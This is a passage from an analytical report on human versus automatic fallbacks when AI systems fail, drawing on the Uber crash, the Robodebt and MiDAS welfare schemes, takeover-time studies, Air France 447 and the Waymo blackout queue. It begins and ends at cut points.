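There is still a good objection to the argument from novelty, which is that an automatic fallback need not anticipate the cause of a failure. A self-driving car can pull over whenever its software cannot determine how to proceed, whatever the cause. This works if the system has a safe state that it can reach by itself. An aircraft at 37,000 feet has no such state, so a person or an automatic system has to keep flying it. Where a safe state exists, novelty is a reason to want a person's judgement after the system has reached it.

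### Somebody to answer for what happens next

The argument from accountability is that a person should decide what to do after a failure that may hurt people, because someone has to answer for what is done next. Only people and organisations can do that, since nobody can punish a program or collect damages from it. And it is fair to hold people responsible only for things they decided or could have changed.

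In practice, responsibility can fall on a human who had limited control over what the system did. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* examines several high-profile accidents in complex automated systems, along with the media coverage of them. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, a community of ethnographers, describes it.

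The Uber crash of 2018 partly fits this description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver, who got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair, because police found that the driver had been streaming a television show. But Uber had chosen to make one person, with little to do for hours, the last safeguard.

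A human-first rule could create many more such cases, because it would make someone answerable for every outcome, including outcomes that person had neither the time nor the information to change. A remote operator who can only confirm a car's proposal would be answerable for the crossing despite having no choice about how to make it.

A defender may reply that the law should hold people responsible only where they had real control. That condition is sensible, but with it the argument no longer requires a person to act straight after the failure, because the law can name a responsible company in advance. Chin and colleagues cite a recent German ruling on Google's AI-written search summaries, which held that the company operating such a system is liable for damage from new statements the system generates. They conclude that meaningful human oversight is essential, but the ruling also shows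 that a court can hold a company liable for a statement that no employee approved.

By contrast, whoever decides whether to restart the system usually has time to look at the evidence and the power to say no, so it is fair to hold that person accountable.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

A person can be held responsible for the next step only if they have the power to take it. Perez studied how often anyone has that power, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 reported harms and near harms. Perez developed a set of questions from 80 of the incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer them for the other 1,400.

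The models had to judge whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. If a stop was feasible but absent, Perez recorded whether the technology was missing or no one had the legal or institutional authority to use it. In 187 incidents the AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No stop: the technology existed, but nobody had the authority to compel or carry out a stop | 506 |
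| No stop: somebody would have had to build the technology | 126 |
| No stop: a stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A company, agency, court or infrastructure provider stopped the system | 209 |
| A technical cut-off stopped the system in real time | 32 |

About 80% of the incidents involved no stop. Institutions made 87% of the stops that did occur. This gives some support to the argument from accountability, because people with authority made most of the stops and were often missing when nobody stopped the system. But many institutional stops are slow, as when a regulator grounds a fleet only after a crash has harmed passengers.

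The pattern also reverses where speed matters most. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, authority was missing in 92% of those with economic harm, but in only 20% of those with physical harm. The figure was 14% for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. In the physical-harm and agentic cases, the technology was usually missing, and a law requiring a person to act would not have supplied it.

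The 340 unused stops are also a warning that giving people the power to act does not ensure that they will. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell and his clothing caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

The two language models that produced these figures agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. For feasibility it was 0.32, which is rather low.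 Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed before the full resolution.

Agreement between the models did not guarantee correct coding either. When Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, he changed the coding in five. He had picked hard cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower. Still, models from rival companies can make the same mistake, as one would expect given the argument from independence.

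The figure of 506 is the most fragile. Perez counted harms from AI-made content, such as deepfakes, as lacking legal authority, though he acknowledges that it is not technically feasible to screen such content reliably. Giving that limitation more weight would move many cases to the other row. There is also no measure of how well the models agreed on this split.

The database is a bigger limitation here because it collects problems that came to public attention, so a backup that quietly prevented harm will rarely appear in it. The 80% is a share of reported incidents, not of all AI failures, and it can't show whether people or automatic fallbacks work better.

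### A hearing from someone who understands

The argument from respect holds that someone who could lose a home or an income because of a decision should be able to explain their side to a human. An explanation is worth little unless the listener can understand it and change the result. On this view, programs cannot understand in the way that matters. A program can record that a form arrived late, but it does not know what it is to miss a deadline because a parent was dying.

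Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case against requiring human decisions in a 2020 article, "A Right to a Human Decision". Huq considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harm to third parties. In Huq's view, none of them justifies a general right. Human officials make mistakes, have biases and often cannot say why they decided as they did. Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also address concerns about privacy and discrimination.

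In statistics, calibration means that among people to whom a model gives a 10% risk of default, about one in ten defaults. This is valuable, but it describes groups. If a bank rejects 1,000 such applicants, about 900 of them would have repaid, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. A hearing gives any one of those 900 a chance to present evidence the model didn't have.

This reply shows why a second look is worth having, but not quite why a human must provide it. Language models can now follow a complicated personal story without getting tired of listening, though people deeply disagree about whether they understand it. Authority is probably a stronger reason to require a human, because an official can make an exception that no rule provides for, and can be made to defend it afterwards. Respect also matters only for some decisions, such as those about loans, benefits and prison sentences.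 It has almost no bearing on what a car should do at a traffic light that has gone out.

### Two welfare agencies without a hearing

Michigan and Australia both removed most human review from decisions about welfare debts. Their mistakes had the same root, which was averaging.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud partly by spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the quarter. A worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job, and honestly claim benefits for the remaining seven. Averaging $6,000 over 13 weeks gives about $460 a week, so the worker would seem to have hidden income while unemployed. The system sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as an admission. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times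 the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its decisions up to August 2015. According to its figures, published in 2017, MiDAS had found fraud in 40,195 cases without any human involvement, and 85% of these findings were wrong. A person had been involved to some extent in another 22,589 fraud findings, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not fully explain the lower error rate. Even with a person involved, there were nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud.

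Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took people's annual income from the tax office, spread it over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. Before Robodebt, staff had investigated such discrepancies themselves. The Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

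Human review before enforcement could have prevented much of this harm. A reviewer who had to confirm each person's actual weekly pay before the agency demanded money would have found most of the averaging errors, and nobody would have lost a tax refund during the review.

But review would have achieved little if the reviewers had orders to accept the average as proof. The central fault in Australia was a policy with no proper legal basis, which people adopted and had opportunities to end. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself establish a debt. The government did not appeal against his decisions, but kept averaging for more than two years. His rulings helped hardly anyone beyond the people whose cases he heard. Perez notes that the government had already stopped raising debts this way by the time the Federal Court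 set aside a Robodebt claim in November 2019.

MiDAS and Robodebt count against any human-first rule that applies only after a failure is detected. Both systems ran just as their operators intended, so such a rule would not have applied until the damage was done. A duty to review every adverse decision, like the one Texas imposes on health insurers, would have applied from the first day. The two cases don't settle the dispute with Huq, because neither system was close to well calibrated and the right he proposes would have prohibited both.

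### Two recent defences of a strong requirement

Chin and colleagues come closest to the universal claim. In safety-critical uses such as military command, they would first restrict where organisations may use AI at all. Where AI is allowed, they say there should "always" be a well-implemented human in the loop. This person needs knowledge of the field, training, support, and awareness of how such arrangements go wrong. These extensive requirements reflect the work that two members of the group, Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller, also did on grading human involvement by real queries. The group acknowledges that the safeguard stops being useful when the person treats the AI's suggestion as beyond challenge.

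This general rule about oversight applies whether or not anything has failed, and it doesn't forbid an automatic safeguard from acting first. The paper's wider conclusion gives some support to automatic fallbacks. The paper argues that since no complex system avoids failure, the aim should be failures that die down instead of spreading, and that no single safeguard is enough to achieve this.

They also want organisations that replace staff with AI to keep a plan for restoring what the staff could do. Shelby argues more bluntly that human oversight is a "fictional" fallback if a firm has let its manual process deteriorate, regardless of what is in its risk register.

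Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for a more flexible requirement. People must be able to veto or adjust an AI system's decisions, but they should need to do so only occasionally, and the effect should be temporary. A driver might pause automatic parking while children walk past, or a warehouse manager might change the size of a single order. The system stays active in the background and then carries on.

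One of Herrmann's examples is a problem for the human-restart rule. Some truck drivers switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway slip roads, because it brakes when cars merge in front of them, and occasionally they forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it restarts automatically and signals that it has done so. The automatic restart is safer here because it doesn't depend on the driver's memory.

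The proposal is untested. Herrmann says that no complete interface of this kind exists yet and the situations it is meant for are too rare and unpredictable to reproduce easily in a laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) does suggest a need. In the 695 incidents it covers, users needed controls between handing everything over and switching the agent off, but few interfaces offered them. This does not show that people would have used such controls well.

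### Which rule each argument supports

A person's independence from the system supports the human-first rule, but only for decisions where the person has information the system lacks and waiting is safe. Examples include approving a missile launch based on one satellite system and collecting a disputed debt. This argument doesn't support the rule for a car in traffic, where waiting can cause harm.

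The case for requiring a human restart is stronger when a failure is new, because a self-check looks for faults that somebody anticipated, and a system may pass it while the real cause remains. The air data unit on flight 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. It worked normally after somebody switched it off and on again, and it was still in service two years later. A human restart would have helped there only if the human had also insisted on knowing the cause. For a routine interruption like the truck driver's, an automatic restart is better.

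Accountability is also a reason to have a human restart the system after a failure serious enough to need an investigation. For the first seconds after a failure, it is instead a reason for the company to agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever its fallback does.

Respect for people supports the human-available rule as a minimum for decisions about them. When an agency is about to take away someone's income, respect supports going further than any of the three rules and having a person check the evidence first, even if no one has noticed a failure.

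## Whether people can take over in time, with enough skill and in sufficient numbers

Every argument for a human fallback assumes that the person can take over when the system fails. Something must detect the failure, and a warning must reach the person. They then need time, an understanding of the situation, practised skill and the authority to change the outcome. If many systems fail at once, there must also be enough people.

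A fallback works only if all seven conditions hold at once, so it can be unreliable even if each condition usually holds. If each held in 95% of failures, independently of the others, all seven would hold in only about 70% (0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.70). In practice they are not independent. A large emergency can shorten the time available, make the situation harder to understand and exhaust the staff all at once, so a fallback that copes well with ordinary failures may still fail in the worst ones.

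### Attention and time

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in a 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", which drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

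Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited both to monitoring an automatic system and to taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be close to a beginner when taking over. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

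The Uber test driver in the 2018 crash was at fault, but Uber had also given the driver a job that Bainbridge described 35 years earlier as close to impossible.

In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to regain control from automation. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. At 110 km/h a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 600 metres in 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and responded faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer.

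Designers have to plan for drivers who are slow to take over, and an average doesn't show how slow some of them are. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to retake control of an automated car when there was no emergency. They typically needed about four and a half seconds, or about six if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from 2 seconds to nearly 26. A later meta-analysis by Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia, in the journal *Human Factors*, also found that drivers take over less well when they are doing another task or get short notice.

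These figures are probably optimistic. They mostly measure how long a driver takes to start steering or braking, and competent control comes later. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. Participants in experiments also expect something to happen within the hour. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster after one takeover in the same session, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without a request.

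If drivers have to take over within two or three seconds, a large share will fail, however well the carmaker designs the alarm. With half a minute's notice, most will at least have their hands on the wheel. The UN driving rules therefore make the car keep driving during the takeover request.

### Understanding what has gone wrong

More time doesn't help much if the person misreads the situation. Air France flight 447 is the standard example. Like Qantas flight 72, it involved an Airbus A330 and was triggered by false air data. On 1 June 2009 the plane was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened next in its 2012 final report.

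| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes manual control and pulls the nose up. The aircraft starts to climb. |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound continuously. |
| About 1 minute 35 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

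The written procedure for unreliable airspeed required little more than holding a set pitch and thrust, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. But the crew never understood that they were in a stall, according to the BEA, and never attempted the recovery.

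The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the measured airspeed as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalling. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed reading became valid again and the warning returned. A crew could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

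The crew of flight 447 had four minutes, far longer than any driver gets, and could have recovered the aircraft for much of that time. They lacked a correct picture of the situation and the practice to act on it. Neither their failure nor the success of the crew on flight 72 shows how often pilots manage to take over. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely.

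A remote operator has even less information to start with, because they see only what the vehicle sends. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so being at the scene did not guarantee a correct decision either.

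The case also bears on who has authority over the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents only give advice, which the car's software may use or reject. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven US companies it questioned gave similar assurances that the software would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin, however, the software followed a wrong answer, and under this arrangement it could also reject a correct one. How often either happens is unknown because all seven refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene.

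*AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page briefing from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, claims that people who have been out of the loop understand the situation less well and are worse at taking over. It gives no data, but it sensibly recommends testing the person and the AI together before relying on either.

### Whether the skill survives

Bainbridge's prediction about fading skill has had one prominent test in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

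Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
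|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the drop, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma missed that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

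The study was observational, though, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The third row of the table gives some reason to suspect this. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, yet detection with AI after the change was lower than detection without it before. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or something else reduced the number of adenomas found that winter, and the study can't show which.

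Three months is also rather short for doctors to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. It seems more likely that they got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark a spot and searched less actively. The effect on patients is the same, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Keeping some work manual may not be enough to preserve skill, however. These doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI during the second period, and it was in those examinations that detection fell.

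### When the person arrives too late

A skilled person may still take over only after the situation has become hard to repair. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied this in customer service on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The stakes there are low, but the experiment is unusually large and measures how the result of a human takeover varies with its timing, which accident reports cannot do.

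In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without it for 17 days. The agent handled standard enquiries, and its supervisors dealt with all other chats themselves. A monitoring program passed a chat to the supervisor if the enquiry exceeded the agent's abilities or if the customer showed frustration or doubt. Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative.

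The agent handled 11,069 chats, and a person took over in 65% of them. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar, fully human one from the control group, using twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches. Customers rated the service from one to five, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

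| Who ended the chat, and why | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after a technical alert | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Person, after an alert about the customer's mood | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Person, on their own initiative | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI agent, with no takeover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

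The human fallback worked after a technical alert, though it took extra time. It mostly didn't work after an alert about the customer's mood, which tended to come late in the chat. Workers also tried less hard when they took over after a mood alert. They replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and were less active in asking questions and offering solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in the other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats were beyond saving.

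Only the assignment of workers was random, so the comparison between kinds of takeover is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole. Mood alerts occur when customers are already unhappy, and some of those customers would have been unhappy with a human from the start. Matching can't fully correct for that. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because customers gave nearly as low a score when the agent finished the job alone, even though repeat contacts didn't increase in those cases. They may have disliked talking to the agent. The six-point rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that late takeovers left problems unsolved.

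Pay may explain some of the low effort. Alibaba apparently paid the workers by volume alone for the kind of enquiry the agent handled, though they earned a quality bonus on other chats. A chat with an angry customer takes 40% longer, so the workers would earn nothing extra for the additional time.

The agent of 2024 was primitive by current standards, and a newer one would need people to step in less often, but late alerts would still be a problem. Supervisors who stepped in early got better results than those who waited for the mood alert, so a company could set the alert to go off sooner. It would then need more supervisors, because they would also be called in when nothing was wrong.

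### More requests than people

The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 is the best-documented case of too few people being available to take over from an AI system. People have quoted its figures inconsistently, so the figures need clarifying first.

Waymo (2026), the company's filing to the state regulator, reports 1,593 stops. Only 829 cars operated in the area, and a spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that some had stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on the city's hearing of 2 March, refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Both apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

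The company and the city give similar counts of the cars that someone had to retrieve. The company told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two more cars. The city counted at least 63.

None of these numbers measures the queue for human help. The regulator intends to count only stops in which the car can't proceed without outside assistance, but Waymo says its total also includes cars caught in ordinary congestion. The company has not published how many confirmation requests its cars sent or how long they waited for an answer. At the hearing, it declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

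Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours, according to Waymo's filing, the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Koopman told Fortune that it should have done so as soon as the cars started having problems. Waymo said at the hearing that it did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

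Waymo's February post on remote assistance said that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. KQED mistakenly reported this as the total number the company employs. The figure dates from two months after the blackout and doesn't show how many agents were working that evening. With so few agents per car, the arrangement relies heavily on cars needing help at different times. That is a reasonable assumption when the problem is a double-parked lorry or badly marked roadworks, but it fails when a third of a city loses its traffic lights.

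Senators and supervisors have concentrated on the agents in the Philippines. The median delay each way is about 250 milliseconds for the foreign centres and 150 for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second may matter when an agent answers a question about a moving school bus, but it is trivial compared with a queue that lasts minutes.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a robotaxi company has 40 remote staff, who each clear one request a minute. On a normal evening 20 requests arrive every minute, so the staff are busy half the time and nobody waits long. If a power cut then raises arrivals to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 requests every minute.

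The staff still clear 40, so the backlog grows by 20 requests every minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting. If the staff answer them in order, the newest will wait 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes. In general, if *a* requests arrive per minute and the staff clear *c*, the newest request after *t* minutes will wait (*a* − *c*)*t* ÷ *c* minutes.

| Minutes since the power failed | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest request |
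|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The company had twice the staff it needed on a normal evening but still fell behind. Late reinforcements help less than one might expect. If 20 more people start work at the half-hour, the 60 staff can only keep pace with new arrivals, so the queue stays at 600 cars, each now waiting 10 minutes. To clear the backlog within another ten minutes, the company would need 120 people. Even if the lights came back at the half-hour and arrivals fell to 20, the original staff would need 30 more minutes to catch up.

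In practice, requests for help also rise as the queue lengthens, because a waiting robotaxi blocks others, which then get stuck and need help too. Smith suspects that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would, though he labels this as speculation. When robotaxis block one another, someone has to free them in the right order, and a queue that treats each car separately can't identify that order. Smith also points out that if the blackout had taken down the wireless networks, no number of remote staff could have helped.

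The company could instead reduce the number of requests. If the cars crossed dark junctions without asking two times out of three, 20 requests would arrive each minute and no queue would form. Waymo has gone partly in this direction by giving its cars more information about outages. An internal alert also now goes off if requests about dead signals surge. The company told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

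Even after these changes, traffic jammed around Waymo cars again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked the state for tighter rules on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. Crowds pose different problems from blackouts, but they also affect many cars at once.

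On 31 March 2026 a fault in the company's own system stopped robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu on roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to GDN Online, and police reported no injuries. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026) quotes a passenger who sat on an overpass among dump trucks for over 90 minutes. The passenger could not get through to customer service at first, and reaching a person later was of little use because everyone who answered could only say they had already sent a specialist.

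A state law in force since July 2026 requires robotaxi companies in California to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. During the blackout, before the law took effect, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. This human-available rule protects the people a stalled car harms, but it regulates only how fast someone answers. The San Francisco fire department's deputy chief told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even when firefighters get through.

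### False assurance

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee public agencies' algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix these problems.

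Green's second conclusion is that requiring human oversight makes the situation worse if the oversight doesn't work, because the requirement gives false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have had to reject, on the grounds that somebody is checking it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. He would also let the public examine both the justification and the evidence.

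Most of Green's evidence comes from people who receive a recommendation, such as a risk score for a defendant, and decide whether to follow it. Taking over from a system that has visibly failed is a different task, and easier in one way, because the person knows something is wrong. The technical alerts at Alibaba show that people can do this well. Green's point about assurance still applies. A regulator who read before December 2025 that Waymo's cars sent uncertain cases to a human for confirmation would probably have counted this as a safety feature, and it did work as one on most days.

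### Staff, drills and retained skill

Defenders of human fallbacks can reply that these are failures of management. Airlines train pilots in simulators for events most of them will never face, and a company that prepared its staff as seriously could expect better results. Shelby turns this reply into three tests for whether human oversight counts as a safeguard: the organisation must have staffed the fallback, those people must still be able to do the work without the AI, and they must exercise the fallback often enough to keep it viable.

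Waymo's remote assistance would have passed these demanding tests on an ordinary day, since its agents answered real requests around the clock. The company says that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It had therefore exercised the fallback, but never at the scale it eventually needed. A fourth test, requiring the exercise to match the worst plausible failure, would have revealed this gap.

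One of Shelby's examples shows why firms find it hard to keep enough skilled people to take over. A company uses an AI assistant for customer enquiries and keeps a contact centre that could handle all of them. This fallback works as long as the centre keeps its size and competence. But the better the assistant works, the more the centre looks like waste, and each round of cuts weakens the fallback without anybody deciding to abolish it. In the robotaxi example, meeting the surge with people alone takes 60 staff, of whom 40 have nothing to do on a normal evening. Automation saves money largely because the firm doesn't have to employ those 40.

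*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed checklist, which came out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines. For monitoring, it covers whether the right information is available and whether the overseer will notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, it covers whether the overseer is able to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and whether any useful action is feasible at that moment. The crew of flight 447 had an audible warning and misinterpreted it. The Uber driver got a warning too late for any useful action. Alibaba's supervisors had the authority to rescue an angry customer but seem to have been unwilling.

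Oversight can be real-time, where people check single outputs, or systemic, where developers look for patterns over days or weeks. Systemic oversight is better suited to catching silent failures. An analyst with a month of scores from a drifting credit model has much more evidence of a problem than an underwriter who sees one odd score.

Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it for hiring revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which could also happen under any rule that requires two human checks. The exercise tested whether people could use the template and whether they found it helpful, but not whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

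### What preparation can and cannot repair

Authority is the easiest condition to fix, because an organisation can grant it in writing and build controls that let people use it. Warnings are nearly as easy to fix, because designers can add sound or vibration and avoid alarms that stop when the danger increases.

People can regain lost skill, but it takes effort. Simulator training works best for failures that someone has anticipated, and the Polish study suggests that mixing assisted and unassisted work may not be enough to maintain skill. An organisation that relies on skilled people should regularly measure their performance without the AI, as the Polish study did, and should treat a decline as a fault in the fallback.

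Better displays and independent sources of information can only partly restore a person's grasp of the situation. Somebody who joins in the middle will always know less than somebody who was following throughout, and even conscientious people lose focus when they watch passively for long periods. Changing the job may help more than training. The Alibaba workers who supervised the agent also kept handling difficult chats themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher than the control group's. This small gain suggests that supervising need not make workers' other work worse.

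If cars fail independently, a company can fix a staff shortage with a modest reserve, even for a large fleet. If they all fail at once, staffing for the peak costs so much that few companies will do it voluntarily. Companies can spread the cost through on-call staff and shared reserves, sort requests by urgency, or have cars stop sending routine ones. A regulator can require a company either to show that its staff could handle a citywide failure or to run only as many cars as they could handle.

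The same arithmetic applies to the bank, though its queue does less immediate damage. Suppose the bank discovers that its credit model has drifted and sends all 1,000 daily applications to underwriters who can review 100. After ten working days, 9,000 applicants are waiting, and the newest faces a delay of 90 working days. Nobody is in physical danger, and the bank can hire more underwriters, but for an applicant who needs the money for a deposit, the delay is in effect a refusal. A human-first rule therefore needs a limit on waiting time, even for decisions that are not urgent.

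Time is the one condition that preparation can't fix. Training can't make a person react in the fifth of a second that the Uber driver had, or make a driver who was looking away reliably competent within three seconds. The only remedy is to give the person more time, so something else has to keep the situation safe until they are ready, and it has to be automatic if a failure can cause serious harm within seconds.

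## Fallbacks that work without a person

Engineers built fallbacks that need no person long before AI existed. George Westinghouse's automatic railway brake of 1872 uses air pressure in a pipe along the train to keep the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure drops and the train brakes, whether or not the driver has noticed. The failure itself triggers the fallback, so the brake does not need a separate detector that could also fail.

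Few AI systems can have anything so neat. Most need a monitor that detects the failure, and a plan for what happens next.

### Five basic designs

The simplest fallback is for the system to stop, which works when stopping leaves it in a safe state. A bank can stop scoring loan applications at any moment, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying until it can land.

A system can hold its last safe setting. A heating controller that loses its temperature sensor, for example, might keep the boiler at its last sensible output. The computers on Qantas flight 72 similarly used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. A held setting goes out of date as conditions change, so it needs a time limit and another fallback for when that limit is reached.

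Handing over to a simpler controller is more ambitious, because the machine keeps working. Engineers choose a controller small enough that they can prove, or confirm by thorough testing, that it keeps the machine within set limits.

Switching to a second system preserves more of the performance, but only if the second system is independent of the first. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft carry two types of flight computer, with different processors and software written by separate teams, so that one programming mistake is less likely to disable both.

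The last option is to continue with fewer functions. A bank whose credit model has drifted could automatically approve only small loans that meet a short list of fixed rules, and hold the rest for an underwriter. But people may not realise which functions have gone. When air data became unreliable on Air France flight 447, the flight computers switched to a mode without the protection that normally prevents a stall. Microsoft notes in its design pattern that users may not notice a switch if the fallback performs almost as well as the main system, and suggests telling them, particularly when the stakes are high.

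Designers often chain these fallbacks. A robotaxi might slow down when one sensor fails, switch to a simpler program when a second sensor fails, and stop if that program can't find a clear path.

### The simplex architecture

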